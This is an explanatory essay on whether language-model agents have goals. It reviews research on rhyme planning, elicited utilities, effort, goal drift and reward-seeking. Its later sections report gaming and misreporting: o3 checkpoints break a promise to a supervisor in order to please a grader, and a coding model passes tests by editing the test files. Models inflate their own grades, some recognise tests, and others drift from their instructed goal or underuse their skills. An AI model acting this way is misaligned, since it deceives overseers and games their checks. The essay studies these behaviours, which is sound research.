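Most current language-model agents write out a chain of thought before they act, in which they can list options and predict what each would lead to. Doing so is decision-time planning, carried out in words by the policy itself. The policy learned to do this because training strengthened reasoning that came before good answers. The agent receives its task as a sentence, much as a goal-conditioned policy receives its goal. But how the agent was built doesn't settle whether its goal is what that sentence describes, the reward or something else.

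### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They found that it often picks the rhyme before it starts a line, even though it produces one token at a time and could wait until the end of the line to pick one.

The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's internal computations. Its units, called features, tend to stand for recognisable things, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced which features contributed to each word of the output. Because this tracing describes only the substitute network, they checked it by changing the same features in the original model.

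Claude completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. These edits had an effect only when made at the line break.

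The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, Claude wrote, "And all the world is wet and green." When they injected "rabbit" into the same poem, the line ended in "a timid hare".

The Sokoban studies lack a test like this, in which the researchers changed only the target and the model found a new way to reach it. The planned word is therefore a represented goal, and the researchers could replace it without retraining the model. Because this goal is a word rather than a reward, a network that has been through reward training can work towards something other than reward. But the goal is small. It concerns the model's next line and lasts for fewer than ten words.

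The researchers examined 25 poems and found planned words in only about half, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Researchers working on a follow-up complained on the funding site Manifund that the evidence came from a single prompt, but this complaint overlooks the 25 poems. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for this kind of planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplets without a chain of thought and is far weaker than current agents, which may plan differently.

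*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for plans in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as it moved towards a goal location in mazes presented as text. Probes decoded both a map of the maze and plans several moves long from the model's internal activity. The longer plans were easier to decode before the model wrote its chain of thought. Afterwards, its activity mostly concerned the next move. Decoding a plan doesn't show that the model follows it, so this is weaker evidence than the rhymes.

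### Preferences between states of the world

We can learn little from a planned rhyme about which states of the world a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about this directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two implied states of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order, and used the answers to estimate the probability of each choice.

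They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P=\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two averages, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts $d/s$ into a probability. If the average for $x$ is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

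A good fit here is more informative than Shah's construction, which supplies a utility function for any behaviour. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,000 numbers and is tested on choices that the researchers held back. The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes had circular preferences, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven recent models and narrower sets of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

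Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. No developer would have chosen some of these utilities. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

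Critics doubt that these answers reveal stable preferences. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders improved the fit. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that similar biases had distorted earlier results on models' moral choices. But *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same across seven languages, reworded questions and long stretches of unrelated software logs.

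Averaging can also make a slight tendency look like a settled preference. Nottingham spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models and came to trust the idea less. Nottingham's essay, *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in wording and context, and weak ones, which appear only as an average over many trials and flip under different conditions.

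In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcome descriptions from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should choose a better version of that outcome at least as often. GPT-5.4 respected this order across all seven versions in 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with model size. The test is strict, because even a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 in how often a model chooses the next better version counts as a failure, and random answers would rarely pass. The models' preferences have considerable order, but less than they would if they came from a single utility function.

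An agent with a goal should also do something about it. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. In half of the prompts, this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other half one it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which was which. The researchers made similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

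| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

Models didn't write detectably better when promised something they prefer, although they could write better when the prompt urged them to. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they weren't completely ignoring the promised consequences, because harmful causes did lower the quality of their work. In this test, the utilities were more like opinions than goals, so they are weak evidence on either side of the dispute about reward. Few models can have earned reward for getting a kayak, so a real desire for one would suggest that training can produce goals other than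 reward. But Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that such preferences affect what models do.

### How hard agents try, and for how long

The goal that matters most in practice is the one in the prompt. An agent can fail to reach it through lack of skill or lack of effort, and a measure of behaviour alone tends to confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved:

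$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the score on the task, and "full use" means that the model applies all of its relevant skills. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could first measure the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as it liked. The researchers tested measuring on its own, then simulated the towers that a model with those measuring errors would build. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16 cm, the result is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

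Every model measured less carefully when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the models still didn't use their skills fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that this kind of effort is a fairly stable trait.

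These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. A model with a low score may still have had a goal. Training may have taught it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, in which case it was weighing building the tower against something else. Such a result fits the view that reward shapes habits at least as well as it fits the view that reward becomes the goal, since these models gained nothing in the test by cutting corners on measurement.

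In one maze, gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it did so every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected useless keys because training had rewarded opening chests. gpt-oss-20b may instead have moved towards the key because keys usually have a purpose in text.

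In longer tasks, an agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal in its instructions, which is called goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund and were instructed to maximise profit. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to pursue another. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and didn't return to the original goal. This is roughly what we would expect from a system that learned to continue text, since the record is evidence of how the agent it is continuing behaves.

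*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two faults that a single drift score does not distinguish. An agent may keep its goal but lose track of which object the goal is about, or the goal may be missing altogether from the text the agent is working with. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a subgoal can also replace the main task. For example, an agent that needs several facts may keep searching one topic after finding the answer, and an agent assigned to check results may reject good ones.

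V-JEPA 2 can't lose its goal in these ways, because it stores the goal image separately and scores every plan against it. A language-model agent's goal is mixed in with everything else it has read, so the agent has to keep picking the goal out. The drift studies show that current agents can do this for a long time, but not that they always will. They also show agents leaving a task for reasons unrelated to reward.

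### Pleasing the grader

An agent that aims to finish its task and one that aims for a good grade will usually act alike, because graders reward finished tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

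Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader likes, it is following the grader. The researchers gave users the opposite preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

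They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, how much the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less.

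Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
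| Late | 87% | 9% |

An agent that aimed only to complete the task would break its promise in both cases, and one that followed its developers would break it only in the second. The late checkpoint matched neither pattern. It had learned about the grader by reading, and it changed its behaviour before it could learn anything by acting, much as the planner changed its route through the maze after tasting the cheese outside it.

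This is strong evidence against the idea that model-free training rarely produces agents that aim at reward. In the second column, the late checkpoint usually gave up the task for what it believed the grader wanted. This comes close to Turner's condition for a reward optimiser but doesn't quite meet it, because the documents also drew attention to honesty and because pleasing the grader might be a means to some other end. Højmark and colleagues count an agent as reward-seeking whether it pursues reward as an end or as a means.

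The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Models can also recognize tests of this kind. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. It had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them. This alone doesn't show that the model was aiming at reward, since training had directly reinforced the edits. But the model had also become much more responsive to the grader's supposed preference for a certain way of writing lists, which its training had not taught it. The average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The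 same kind of training increased the shift in another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a case in which high reward is poor evidence that a model wants reward. The model answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. Writing 1 always gives more reward than an honest lower grade, such as 0.7, and the models did inflate their grades. Turner's account explains this easily, because training strengthened the action of writing a high number.

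Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of grader-awareness in newer models from developers' reports. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but it might serve as a belief about how to succeed rather than as a goal. The same doubt applied to the maze network's representation of the cheese.

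### Goals given in words

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd (2024) described written instructions as one way to select an AI's goal. He expected a language-model agent to pursue the goals people explicitly define for it, as it understands or misunderstands them. He gave training on human feedback a small role in his account of both the risks and the solution.

Much of Herd's account has turned out to be right. A one-sentence instruction is enough to get the same network to manage a fund, fetch a key or stack blocks, and recent agents pursue such goals for longer than older ones did. When they fail, they often do so in ways Herd allowed for, by losing track of what the words refer to or mistaking a subgoal for the whole task.

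Herd seems to have underestimated how much reinforcement learning would matter. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a note about a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint identified the conflict and explicitly chose to satisfy the grader. The model had interpreted the user's request correctly, but training had given something else more weight. This fits Herd's own remark that telling a child not to hit people only suggests a goal to the child.

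How much weight a model gives the words probably depends on the setting. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might try to satisfy its user in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a task resembles the ones it trained on. Coding tasks are the most likely to resemble training tasks, because companies train their models heavily on coding.
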